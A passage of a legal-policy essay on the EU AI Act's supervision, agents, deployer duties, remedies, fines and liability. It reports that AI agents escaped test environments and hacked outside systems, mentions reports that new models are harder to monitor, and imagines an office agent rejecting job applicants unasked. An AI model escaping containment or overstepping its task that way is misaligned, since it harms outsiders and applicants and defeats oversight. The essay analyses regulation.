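Under the guide, thousands of small companies do not become model providers merely by adapting a model for their own customers. But it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The vendor could alter whom the model recommends, or weaken its refusals to help with dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. For ShopHire, the high-risk rules make up for this, because the vendor must test the finished system however much compute it used. Those rules would not apply to a fine-tuned model inside a customer-service chatbot whose maker had excluded high-risk uses.

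A vendor could also sell the fine-tuned model alone and leave other companies to build products on it. If the fine-tuning fell below the one-third guide, the vendor would have no duties as a model provider, and the original developer's documentation would no longer describe the model accurately. If a buyer puts the model into a high-risk system, the vendor counts as a supplier under Article 25(4) and must agree in writing what information it will provide. Article 25(4) does not apply to a buyer building anything else, who has to negotiate for that information.

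### Which products the AI Office alone supervises

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models. A faulty ranking may come from either the system or the model, so two authorities might each examine only part of the problem. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council changed Article 75 to give the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of systems.

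The first consists of systems built on a general-purpose model where the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both. There are exceptions for:

- systems related to products regulated under Annex I, such as lifts;
- critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

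The second group consists of AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. Assessment of these systems starts with the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

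The AI Office is solely responsible for supervising the providers of these systems, and for supervising deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. If a model developer sells its own chatbot, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the shop manager's employer. The national authority also supervises the software company's tool, because a different company made the model. The same applies to ShopHire, but if the original developer bought the vendor, the AI Office would take over even though the product and its applicants would be the same.

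Ownership is a sensible basis for dividing supervision, although it has little to do with risk. A company that controls both the model and the product can correct a fault in either, and one authority can order it to do so. If a system in either of these two groups needs an outside assessment before sale, as some biometric systems do, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment and the Commission must have notified bodies carry it out.

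ChatGPT now belongs to both groups, at least in part. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), the designation covers the functions that retrieve information and probably excludes much of the conversation. A request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Digital Services Act, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not. This split matters less under the AI Act, where the AI Office normally supervises the whole product because OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models it runs on.

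Paragraph 12 could upset that arrangement. If a chatbot whose provider excludes no uses is intended for every high-risk use, it is also intended to help judges and control water supplies, and the first group makes exceptions for both. A national authority could therefore argue that the chatbot falls outside the AI Office's sole responsibility. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted vague advertising to change who supervises ChatGPT. Applying each exception only to the use it names would be better, but the argument remains possible because Article 75 refers to "systems".

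### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent receives a goal and selects its own steps and tools. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy, so it covers agents. However, the concept of intended purpose is difficult to apply to a task that nobody has described in advance.

Suppose the retailer gives an office agent access to its email and calendar and writes, "Fill the six Saturday jobs by Friday." The agent opens 300 applications, sends them through the CV converter and, though nobody told it to rank anyone, scores them by a rule it made up. It then invites twelve people and sends the rest rejections.

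In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats linked actions like these as parts of one system, as it does the modules of a divided ranking tool. But it does so only where the steps together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose, and it expects the provider to assess the intended use before putting the system on the market. The agent's maker cannot assess a combination of steps that the agent will first put together months later, when a customer is using it.

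The agent's classification therefore depends mainly on how its maker describes it. Paragraph 12 clearly covers an agent advertised as able to handle any office job, and the Commission would treat it as high-risk from the start. If the maker instead excludes recruitment, the retailer's instruction to fill six jobs probably changes the agent's purpose, because filling jobs is recruitment however the agent does it.

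Responsibility is harder to assign if the retailer writes only "Clear my inbox" and the agent rejects the job applicants it rates as weak. A chatbot would rank applicants only if someone asked it to, but here the retailer has given an ordinary office instruction, and the maker has excluded recruitment as a use. Under a literal reading of the Act, nobody might count as the provider of a high-risk system, even though software has turned people down for jobs.

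Makers could largely prevent this by building the exclusion into the agent, for example by having it stop and ask for a person whenever a task turns into judging applicants. The Commission could encourage this by accepting an exclusion for agents only if the software enforces it. The amended Article 5 already takes a similar approach to intimate images, where a provider can break the law by failing to guard against a foreseeable result. Annex III contains no such rule, so the Commission might need the legislators to add one.

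Agents also make it harder to classify the tools they use. Under the Commission's draft, a preparatory tool such as the CV converter keeps its exemption if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence an individual case. An agent that scores the converted CVs could make the converter fail the second condition without its maker knowing. The maker should not lose the exemption because of someone else's agent. It would be fairer to place the duties on the company that supplied or set up the agent for hiring, since that company can see which tools the agent uses, or at least limit them.

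The provider of a high-risk agent also needs written agreements with the suppliers of its tools. An agent that finds a paid translation service the day before a deadline can't wait for an agreement to be negotiated. The provider could solve this by limiting the agent to a fixed list of tools and testing them together. The agent would be less flexible, but an assessor would have a defined system to examine, and the logs could record which tool handled each CV.

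DLA Piper expects that deciding whether a system materially influences a decision may require looking at how people use it, since "support" tools can determine outcomes in complex workflows. That is especially true of agents, but an authority can apply this test only after an agent has been used, and the provider has to classify it before then. The provider could run the agent on a few hundred ordinary office instructions, including the one about the inbox, and count how often it ends up judging job applicants.

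## Who answers for a system in use: monitoring, enforcement and liability

Once the retailer starts using the CV-ranking tool, it shares responsibility with the software company that made the tool. The software company, as provider, must keep checking how the tool performs and report serious failures. The retailer, as deployer, must use the tool properly and tell applicants about it. An applicant who thinks the tool treated her unfairly has some rights, mostly against the retailer.

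### The retailer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers must do. The retailer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and "necessary support". A recruiter who has one afternoon to review 300 applications has the authority to overrule the tool but not enough support. The retailer must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It is responsible for the mistake if it runs warehouse applications through a tool built for shop-floor jobs.

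If the retailer has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and stop using the tool. This duty is strict, but it depends on the retailer noticing the problem. Article 26 requires the retailer to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the software company's manual largely determines what the retailer checks. The retailer could discover a problem if the instructions include checking the share of men and women recommended each quarter, but probably won't if its only instruction is to "monitor performance".

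In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave deployers like the retailer a new right to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias, under strict conditions. The paragraph that permits this explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Job applicants are not yet workers, but another paragraph of Article 26 requires deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people to inform those people. The article does not prescribe the wording or timing of this second notice. A sentence on the application form would probably be enough, and it would not have to explain how the tool works.

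An older version of the tool may be exempt from all of this. The Article 111 exemption for unchanged older systems applies to their "operators", and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that this term includes deployers, so the exemption seems to cover the retailer as well as the software company. An applicant ranked in 2029 by a version first sold in November 2027 might have no right under the Act even to know that the tool was used.

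### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A public hospital that ranks nurses with the tool must do the assessment, but the retailer does not have to, even if the retailer rejects far more people.

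The assessment has six parts:

1. the process in which the deployer will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the groups of people likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
5. the arrangements for human oversight;
6. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The hospital sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve them, or the hospital to abandon a tool if the results are poor.

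In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessment, which the AI Office developed with advice from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to Uuk, deployers will have to use the final version, and the Commission plans to turn it into an automated tool. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027. Deployers could also volunteer to try out the draft. These trials may reveal questions that some deployers can't answer, for example a hospital's human-resources department. Under the Omnibus, a deployer that has already covered a point in its data-protection assessment can refer to that assessment or copy the relevant part.

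In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises the duty's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards", and calls for active participation in the assessments. The criticism of scope is convincing for recruitment, where the size of the employer matters more to applicants than its legal form. Participation would help most with the fourth part. Nurses who have taken career breaks could tell the hospital about a risk its managers might never think of.

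Public authorities must at least put a summary of their assessment's findings in the EU database. Banks and insurers have no such duty, so their customers will usually not see the assessment.

### What the provider must monitor

Article 72 requires the software company to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use, following the monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to impose a template for these plans, but the European Parliament and Council made the template voluntary in 2026 so that each provider could fit the plan to its own organisation. That is reasonable, but authorities will find it harder to compare providers' plans.

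For recruitment tools, the data that are easiest to collect are misleading because they cover only the people hired. In the invented test, the revised tool recommended 710 of the 2,000 applicants. The retailer will learn how well some of them work once it has hired them, but it will learn nothing about the other 1,290, of whom 220 were suitable. The software company therefore cannot tell from a retailer's satisfaction with its new staff whether the tool is excluding good applicants.

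The company can find suitable applicants who were rejected only by checking the rejected CVs. If experienced recruiters read a random 300 of the 1,290 CVs without seeing the scores, they should find about 51 suitable applicants. Comparing the men and women among them would need a larger sample. The retailer holds the CVs, so the company also needs its cooperation. Article 26 requires deployers to pass information to the provider "where relevant", which is too vague to guarantee a sample every quarter. The company should therefore write the sampling into its sales contract.

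### Serious incidents

If monitoring or a complaint reveals a serious incident, the provider must report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines, which run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
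| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

These are the latest deadlines allowed. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first.

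Unlawful discrimination by the ranking tool belongs in the second row, but it is hard to decide when the company has become "aware" of it. Suppose a quarterly check shows that the gap between the rates at which the tool overlooks suitable men and suitable women has grown from 5 percentage points to 15. The company knows about the gap, but could argue that nobody has yet established a breach of equality law. If it waited for a court ruling, the report would arrive years late and the deadline would be pointless. It is safer for the company to report as soon as the gap appears to be real, and authorities could act in time only if "aware" is read this way.

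After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. The software company should therefore save a copy of the faulty version before it retrains the tool. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must tell equality bodies and similar organisations about incidents involving fundamental rights.

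The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, but published only a draft that September. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. To spot one, national authorities would have to compare reports from, say, ten retailers using the same tool, because a single report would not reveal much of a pattern.

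Sources differ on when the reporting duty starts. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, but Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Both dates have a basis in the law because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk but not Article 73 itself. Until those rules apply, recruitment tools are not legally high-risk and their providers have nothing to report, so the central bank's date is the useful one.

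### What a rejected applicant can do

Suppose a woman applies for a shop-floor job in 2028 and is rejected within an hour. She suspects that the hiring tool marked her down for the four years she spent at home with her children.

She can start by asking the retailer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, under the European Commission's *Article 86*. She has this right only if the retailer based its decision on the tool's output, the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the last condition depends on her own view, she doesn't have to prove discrimination first.

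A helpful answer would be that the tool scored her 41 out of 100, that the recruiter opened only CVs above 60, and that her limited sales experience lowered the score most. The retailer can give that answer only if the tool shows it the reasons for a score. The retailer could also deny that the right applies by arguing that the recruiter made the decision. That defence would be weak if the recruiter never opened her CV, but she may need the tool's logs to prove that.

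An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this right may have little practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of a similar right in the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the right. But the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover decisions based *solely* on automated processing. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice interpreted this to include a credit score on which a lender "draws strongly". A recruiter who never looks below the cut-off may therefore fall under the GDPR, while one who reads most of the CVs but is still swayed by the ranking may fall only under Article 86. The new right is a modest addition, but it covers the way employers are supposed to use this tool, with a person making the final choice.

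Her other options are in the table.

| Whom she can approach | What she can get | What she cannot get |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Notice that it uses the tool, an explanation, and a copy of her own data under the GDPR | Other applicants' CVs and scores; the technical documentation |
| Software company | The public entry in the EU database | An explanation under Article 86; the test reports |
| Market surveillance authority | A way to complain under Article 85 | Compensation, the job, or a guaranteed investigation |
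| Equality body | Advice and, in some countries, help with a claim | A general right to see the documents that the body obtains |
| Court | Compensation, if she can establish discrimination | Automatic access to the evidence |

Anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain under Article 85. According to *Section 4*, an unofficial guide to these remedies, complaints are the most likely source of scrutiny that does not start with a regulator. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act doesn't entitle complainants to a decision on their individual complaints.

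Equality law helps her somewhat in court. If she establishes facts from which a judge may presume discrimination, the retailer must prove there was none. Those facts are hard to find. In the Meister case in 2012, a rejected job applicant wanted to know whether the employer had hired someone else and why. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to the information, although a judge could count the employer's complete refusal to provide any as one sign of discrimination.

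The applicant's best evidence would be the software company's own figures for the gap between men and women. An explanation of her score can't reveal that gap because it concerns only her. An equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for the test reports, so she would do well to complain to both. Her chances then depend on whether her country has an authority that responds.

### National authorities and fines

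A market surveillance authority can demand the technical documentation and the training data, and may inspect the source code if it can't otherwise establish whether a system complies. It can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Under Article 82, it can act even against a compliant system if that system presents a risk.

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Delays in setting them up were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, but the Omnibus does not give how many countries were behind. Uuk reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance and banned practices at a meeting in November, so some authorities are at work. The number of designated authorities would be a poor measure of readiness, because a government can designate one long before it hires anyone who can check a test on 2,000 CVs.

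The Act sets the maximum fines.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers of AI systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | €15 million or 3% |

For large companies, the higher figure in each row is the limit. A retailer with a turnover of €5 billion could pay up to €150 million for breaking Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies to breaches concerning AI systems. A software company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore pay at most €600,000 for the same breach.

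The Omnibus extended the lower maximum fines to small mid-caps, except for banned practices. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million can be fined up to €3.5 million for a banned practice. If it hires enough people to become a small mid-cap, the maximum rises to €35 million, even if its turnover stays the same. There is no obvious reason for this increase.

The list of duties in the second row includes Article 26 but omits Articles 27 and 86, so national law determines the penalty if the hospital skips its impact assessment or the retailer refuses to explain a rejection. Member states must provide effective penalties for every breach, but an applicant's right to an explanation may still have much less force in one country than in another.

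### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has two sets of powers, one for the AI systems that it alone supervises and another for general-purpose models. Since the Omnibus, Articles 75a to 75d have governed the first. Under them, the AI Office can:

- demand information, and access to a system with explanations of how it works;
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms;
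- order a company to keep documents;
- make a company's promises legally binding and close the case;
- order changes, impose fines and add daily penalties.

A daily penalty can reach 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, so each day of delay could cost it up to €2.7 million. That may give it a stronger incentive to answer quickly than a single fine several years later.

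The company has protections too. Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and let it see the file, apart from confidential and internal documents. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The AI Office must publish its decisions. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, and the Office must answer within four months.

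The powers over models come from the original Act, and the Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. It can request documents under Article 91. If they are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and bring in independent experts. Under Article 93, it can require safeguards or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out in The Next Web that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". But Article 101 provides no daily penalties, so the AI Office can put more pressure on OpenAI over ChatGPT than over the model inside it.

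The software company can complain to the AI Office if the supplier of its language model breaks the rules, for example by withholding information it was supposed to provide. A complaint about bias in the model would be harder to make, although the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

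Some of the procedure is still in draft. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes proposed rules on how the Commission will evaluate models, choose experts and conduct cases that may end in fines. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, has commented on similar rules for AI systems in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The AI Office's funding is also uncertain. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee any particular sum.

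### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies disclosed what had happened. The case is the first important test of the Commission's new powers over AI models. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before those powers began.

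The two companies handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

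In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic.

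Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these events. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. If the companies were testing unreleased models, the wording favours them.

There are three possible replies. First, the exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so it would not cover tests on a released model. Second, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. But the Act defines such testing as something a provider does deliberately to gather data, so an accidental escape fits the definition poorly. Third, and most persuasively, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. Including "development" would mean little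 if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources seem to have had something similar in mind when they said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

A court would have to reconcile the two articles. It could hold that a company with advanced models already on the market must manage the risks of developing the next one, while a laboratory that has released nothing remains exempt. This reading would cover OpenAI and Anthropic without burdening university research. It would also be sensible, because the summer's incidents showed that a model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it.

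The case also bears on a complaint in the open letter to EU leaders, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Three non-profits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote the letter, and two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow its requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The inquiry so far supports their complaint, because the Commission is relying on the companies to report how many incidents there were, and a company could leave out an incident that it had missed or chosen not to disclose. An evaluation under Article 92 would show what a model can do, but finding an undisclosed incident would require internal records, so the power to demand documents matters as much as the power to test.

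### Liability for harm

Fines go to the public budget, so people who suffer harm need a separate route to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed two directives for this purpose. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue anyone whose fault in developing or using AI had caused damage. It would have let courts order a provider or user to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

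The other proposal became law as the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not at fault, and it expressly treats software as a product. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The maker of a faulty component, such as a language model, can be liable too. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects it introduces through later updates.

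The lift's fault detector shows how the AI Act can matter in such a case. Suppose the detector misses a worn brake in 2029 and a passenger breaks her leg. She knows nothing about the software. Under the directive, her claim could go as follows:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the technical documentation, the test reports and the logs, while protecting trade secrets.
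2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the documents show that the detector broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court also presumes a defect. An untested detector could breach Article 9 of the AI Act. One that cannot keep the required logs would breach Article 12, and the directive's recitals mention missing logs as an example.
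4. If the defect is of a kind that typically causes such an injury, the court presumes that it did.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, for instance by proving that someone had switched the detector off. If the technology is so complex that the passenger still faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, the court can presume either or both, as long as she shows that they are likely.

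The third step works only if the AI Act's requirements applied to the detector, and they don't apply to models that were already on the market in August 2028 and haven't been changed since. A passenger hurt by one of those detectors can still use the other steps and rely on breaches of lift law. Postponing the high-risk duties has therefore also weakened some people's position in court, which the legislators did not mention when they explained the postponement.

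The new directive offers the rejected applicant almost no help. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Its recitals state that discrimination and purely financial loss do not create liability on their own. She can claim under equality law, national rules on fault or, if somebody misused her personal data, the GDPR. The withdrawn directive would have covered claims like hers and let a court order the software company to produce its test reports. Without it, her access to those reports depends on national procedure.

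## Whether a lawful AI system is thereby a trustworthy one

By January 2028 the software company could have done everything the Act requires of it. Its CV-ranking tool would have a complete technical file, a signed declaration and a CE mark. A job applicant who learned this would know that the tool was lawful, but she might still wonder whether she had good reason to trust it.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party under risk and uncertainty about that party's intentions. Trustworthiness is whatever makes that willingness sensible. People can trust a poor tool because it is well advertised, or distrust a good one because employers have treated people like them badly. Trust is well placed when it matches how trustworthy its object is. By this standard,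 a law on AI could fail by producing too much trust as well as too little.

### Compliance as a guarantee

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain that the requirements for high-risk systems exist to ensure that these systems "are trustworthy". Recital 123 of the Act, which De Cooman (2025) quotes in *‘I trust you because you distrust AI’*, similarly presents the conformity assessment as a way to ensure a high level of trustworthiness. The reasoning seems to be:

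1. An AI system is trustworthy if it poses no unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. A system that meets the Act's requirements poses no such risk.
3. So a system that meets the Act's requirements is trustworthy.

The second premise is too strong, and the legislators evidently knew it. Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Nobody would need that power if compliance ruled out such risks. A defender can claim instead that compliance makes unacceptable risks unlikely. That is plausible, but then a lawful system is only probably trustworthy. How likely that is depends on how good the standards are, how honestly providers test and how often authorities check. Nobody can know how likely it is for recruitment tools before the duties begin.

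Another defence makes the first premise true by definition. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, distinguished a legal notion of trustworthiness, which concerns the management of risk, from the ethical one. Writing about the 2021 draft, they thought companies would no longer be able to hide behind their own codes of ethics, because trustworthiness would be "ineluctably defined in law". The final Act does not define the word, and a legal definition would not help the applicant. A company that calls its lawful tool trustworthy tells her nothing new if the word just means "compliant", and if it means more, someone still has to show that compliance makes a tool trustworthy in that fuller sense.

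*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024), which is mainly about digital health, offers a better defence that does not need compliance to guarantee anything. A patient cannot investigate every doctor, drug and device she depends on, so she relies on signs such as a medical licence, which Ho and Caals call "proxies of trustworthiness". For a high-risk AI system, these proxies include the risk-management process, the data checks, the logs and the CE mark. Relying on them is reasonable, even if a few providers are dishonest, as long as the arrangements behind them expose people who don't deserve trust and hold them to account.

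They add an idea from the philosopher J. Adam Carter, who treats trusting and responding to trust as two performances that succeed or fail by corresponding standards. When cooperation goes well, one person trusts competently and the other competently does what the first relied on them to do. The Act gives both sides common aims, such as protecting health and fundamental rights, for judging how well they have done. On this account, the CE mark gives the retailer a reason to think the ranking tool is trustworthy without making it so, just as a licence gives the patient a reason to trust a doctor she has never met.

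This defence works only if the signs are harder to get for a bad product than for a good one. The software company produces all of its own signs, since no notified body assesses recruitment tools. The main deterrent to signing a false declaration is the chance that an authority finds out. Even an outside assessor may miss a bad product, as happened with PIP's breast implants. Ho and Caals have described the conditions that would make it reasonable to trust lawful systems, but national authorities have yet to create them.

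They also apply the account too broadly when they suggest that "certification by the provider" gives assurance about a low-risk system. The Act requires no such certificate. The maker of the CV converter only has to document why its product is exempt and register it, and the maker of a spam filter has to do neither.

Ho and Caals concede that the usual signs of trustworthiness are inadequate in regulatory sandboxes, where a provider develops or tests an innovative system under an authority's supervision, and in tests under real-world conditions. In a sandbox, the provider and the authority agree on a plan that sets out the objectives, conditions and methods, and they may have to work out new signs of trustworthiness as they go. Ho and Caals call this "participatory trust". The concession may apply more widely than they intend, because an office agent that chooses its own tools can be just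 as unfamiliar after it goes on general sale, when its customers have only the usual signs to rely on.

### Risks that experts find acceptable

Laux and colleagues deny that the Act has the right concept of trustworthiness in the first place. Their argument, which they made about the 2021 draft, has two premises:

1. The Act treats an AI system as trustworthy when experts, usually the provider's own, judge its risks acceptable.
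2. Whether people have good reason to trust a system depends on more than that judgement.

Laux and colleagues conclude that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They cite the draft, which banned "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and said that a conformity assessment before sale would ensure trustworthiness. The last two points survive in the final Act, as De Cooman's quotations from Recital 123 and Article 9(5) show. Laux and colleagues found no notion of acceptable risk in the Commission's 2020 White Paper, but it was already important in the expert group's 2019 guidelines.

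The second premise rests on a review of research about trust in public-sector AI. In April 2022, Laux and colleagues searched two academic databases and found 541 different papers. After screening, they kept 71, of which 38 were mainly normative (about what should make people trust AI) and 33 mainly empirical (about what does). They sorted these papers by four variables because researchers in this field use "trust" in so many ways that their results are hard to compare.

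| Variable | Possible values | What they selected |
|---|---|---|
| Who trusts | Citizens or public servants | Citizens |
| What they trust | Institutions, individuals or technology | Public institutions, or laws meant to strengthen trust in public-sector AI |
| Role of trust | A cause of something else, or a result | A result |
| Type of study | Normative or empirical | Both |

Only 13 normative and nine empirical papers qualified. None of the empirical studies had participants from the EU, which is a serious gap in the evidence for a law meant to win the trust of EU citizens.

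The variables are useful because "nurses trust the hospital's AI" could mean that the nurses trust the software, the managers who use it, the hospital, or the laws that bind the hospital. The technical file is mostly evidence about the software, so it won't reassure a nurse who thinks the managers will use the ranking as an excuse to reject people they dislike.

The normative papers list further conditions for deserving trust:

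- People can challenge a decision and obtain redress, for example through an ombudsman.
- They can consent, which means little if a public service offers no alternative to the AI system.
- Institutions are open with the public about failures.
- Those who lack the expertise to judge a system can rely on intermediaries that are trustworthy themselves.
- No few companies dominate the data and the research.

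The final Act does better on this list than the draft did, since it includes a right to complain and a limited right to an explanation. It does less to ensure openness. A provider must report a serious incident to the authorities, but the applicants whom the ranking tool wrongly rejected may never hear of it.

Ho and Caals answer the charge of conflation by arguing that the Act uses acceptable risk to bring AI systems into line with regulation, without equating it with trustworthiness. This is a fair reading of the text, because no article equates the two. But the Act contains no other test of trustworthiness, so a company that has judged its risks acceptable and finished its assessment has nothing further to prove. The Act therefore conflates the two in practice, even if its drafters did not intend it to.

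Laux and colleagues make a weaker objection when they argue that trustworthiness develops over time and cannot be a yes-or-no label that a system earns before sale. The Act requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to monitor it in use. But the label is all that most people see, and the ranking tool's CE mark would look the same after five years whether the provider had monitored the tool carefully or neglected it.

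### What participation could add

The normative papers mostly favour participation, meaning that the people an AI system affects have a say in how institutions assess and use it. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?*, which summarises an article by Laux and colleagues, credits them with the idea of putting lay people on risk-assessment boards. In the article, they are more cautious, noting that lay people know much less than developers and asking at a minimum for impartial and independent intermediaries.

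An applicant who can't evaluate a test on 2,000 CVs can still notice whether the company let outsiders examine it. Laux and colleagues think this may influence her more than the company's own judgement about risk, and they want intermediaries who deserve that influence. They worry about notified bodies, because providers choose and pay them, and a body that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The software company, which doesn't need a notified body, could commission and publish a private audit, but the Act gives it no particular reason to.

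Participation would help with some parts of the assessment more than others. Applicants have as good a claim as engineers to decide whether a 6-point gap between men and women is tolerable, and legislators dropped a clause that might have given them a say. But deliberation can't establish whether the gap is really 5 points or 11. A panel could also approve a 15-point gap, and suitable women would then have still less reason to rely on the tool, even if the vote was fair.

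A measure's effect on public trust is a poor guide to its value. Laux and colleagues point out that telling people a human takes part in a decision may increase their trust even if that person has almost no influence on the outcome. A company that wanted only to be trusted could therefore hire a recruiter to approve an AI system's decisions without reviewing them.

### The law as a minimum

The expert group's 2019 guidelines defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and the group said that its principles went "beyond formal compliance with existing laws", as quoted by Urquhart and colleagues. On that definition, a lawful system may not be trustworthy, because it may not be ethical or robust.

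The argument is valid, but a defender of the Act could reject the definition. The best evidence for the definition in the Act is Article 95, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Some of these codes extend the high-risk requirements to systems below that tier. Others are for all AI systems, including high-risk ones, and may cover the 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, environmental impact, inclusive design, stakeholder participation and the protection of vulnerable people. If meeting the mandatory requirements were enough to make a system trustworthy, the maker of a compliant high-risk system would have no reason to adopt the guidelines as well.

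A defender might answer that these extras are good but not parts of trustworthiness. This is convincing for the environment, because low electricity use gives an applicant no more reason to trust a ranking tool. It is much less convincing for vulnerable people, because applicants with disabilities have a reason to distrust a tool if its provider has never considered how it treats them.

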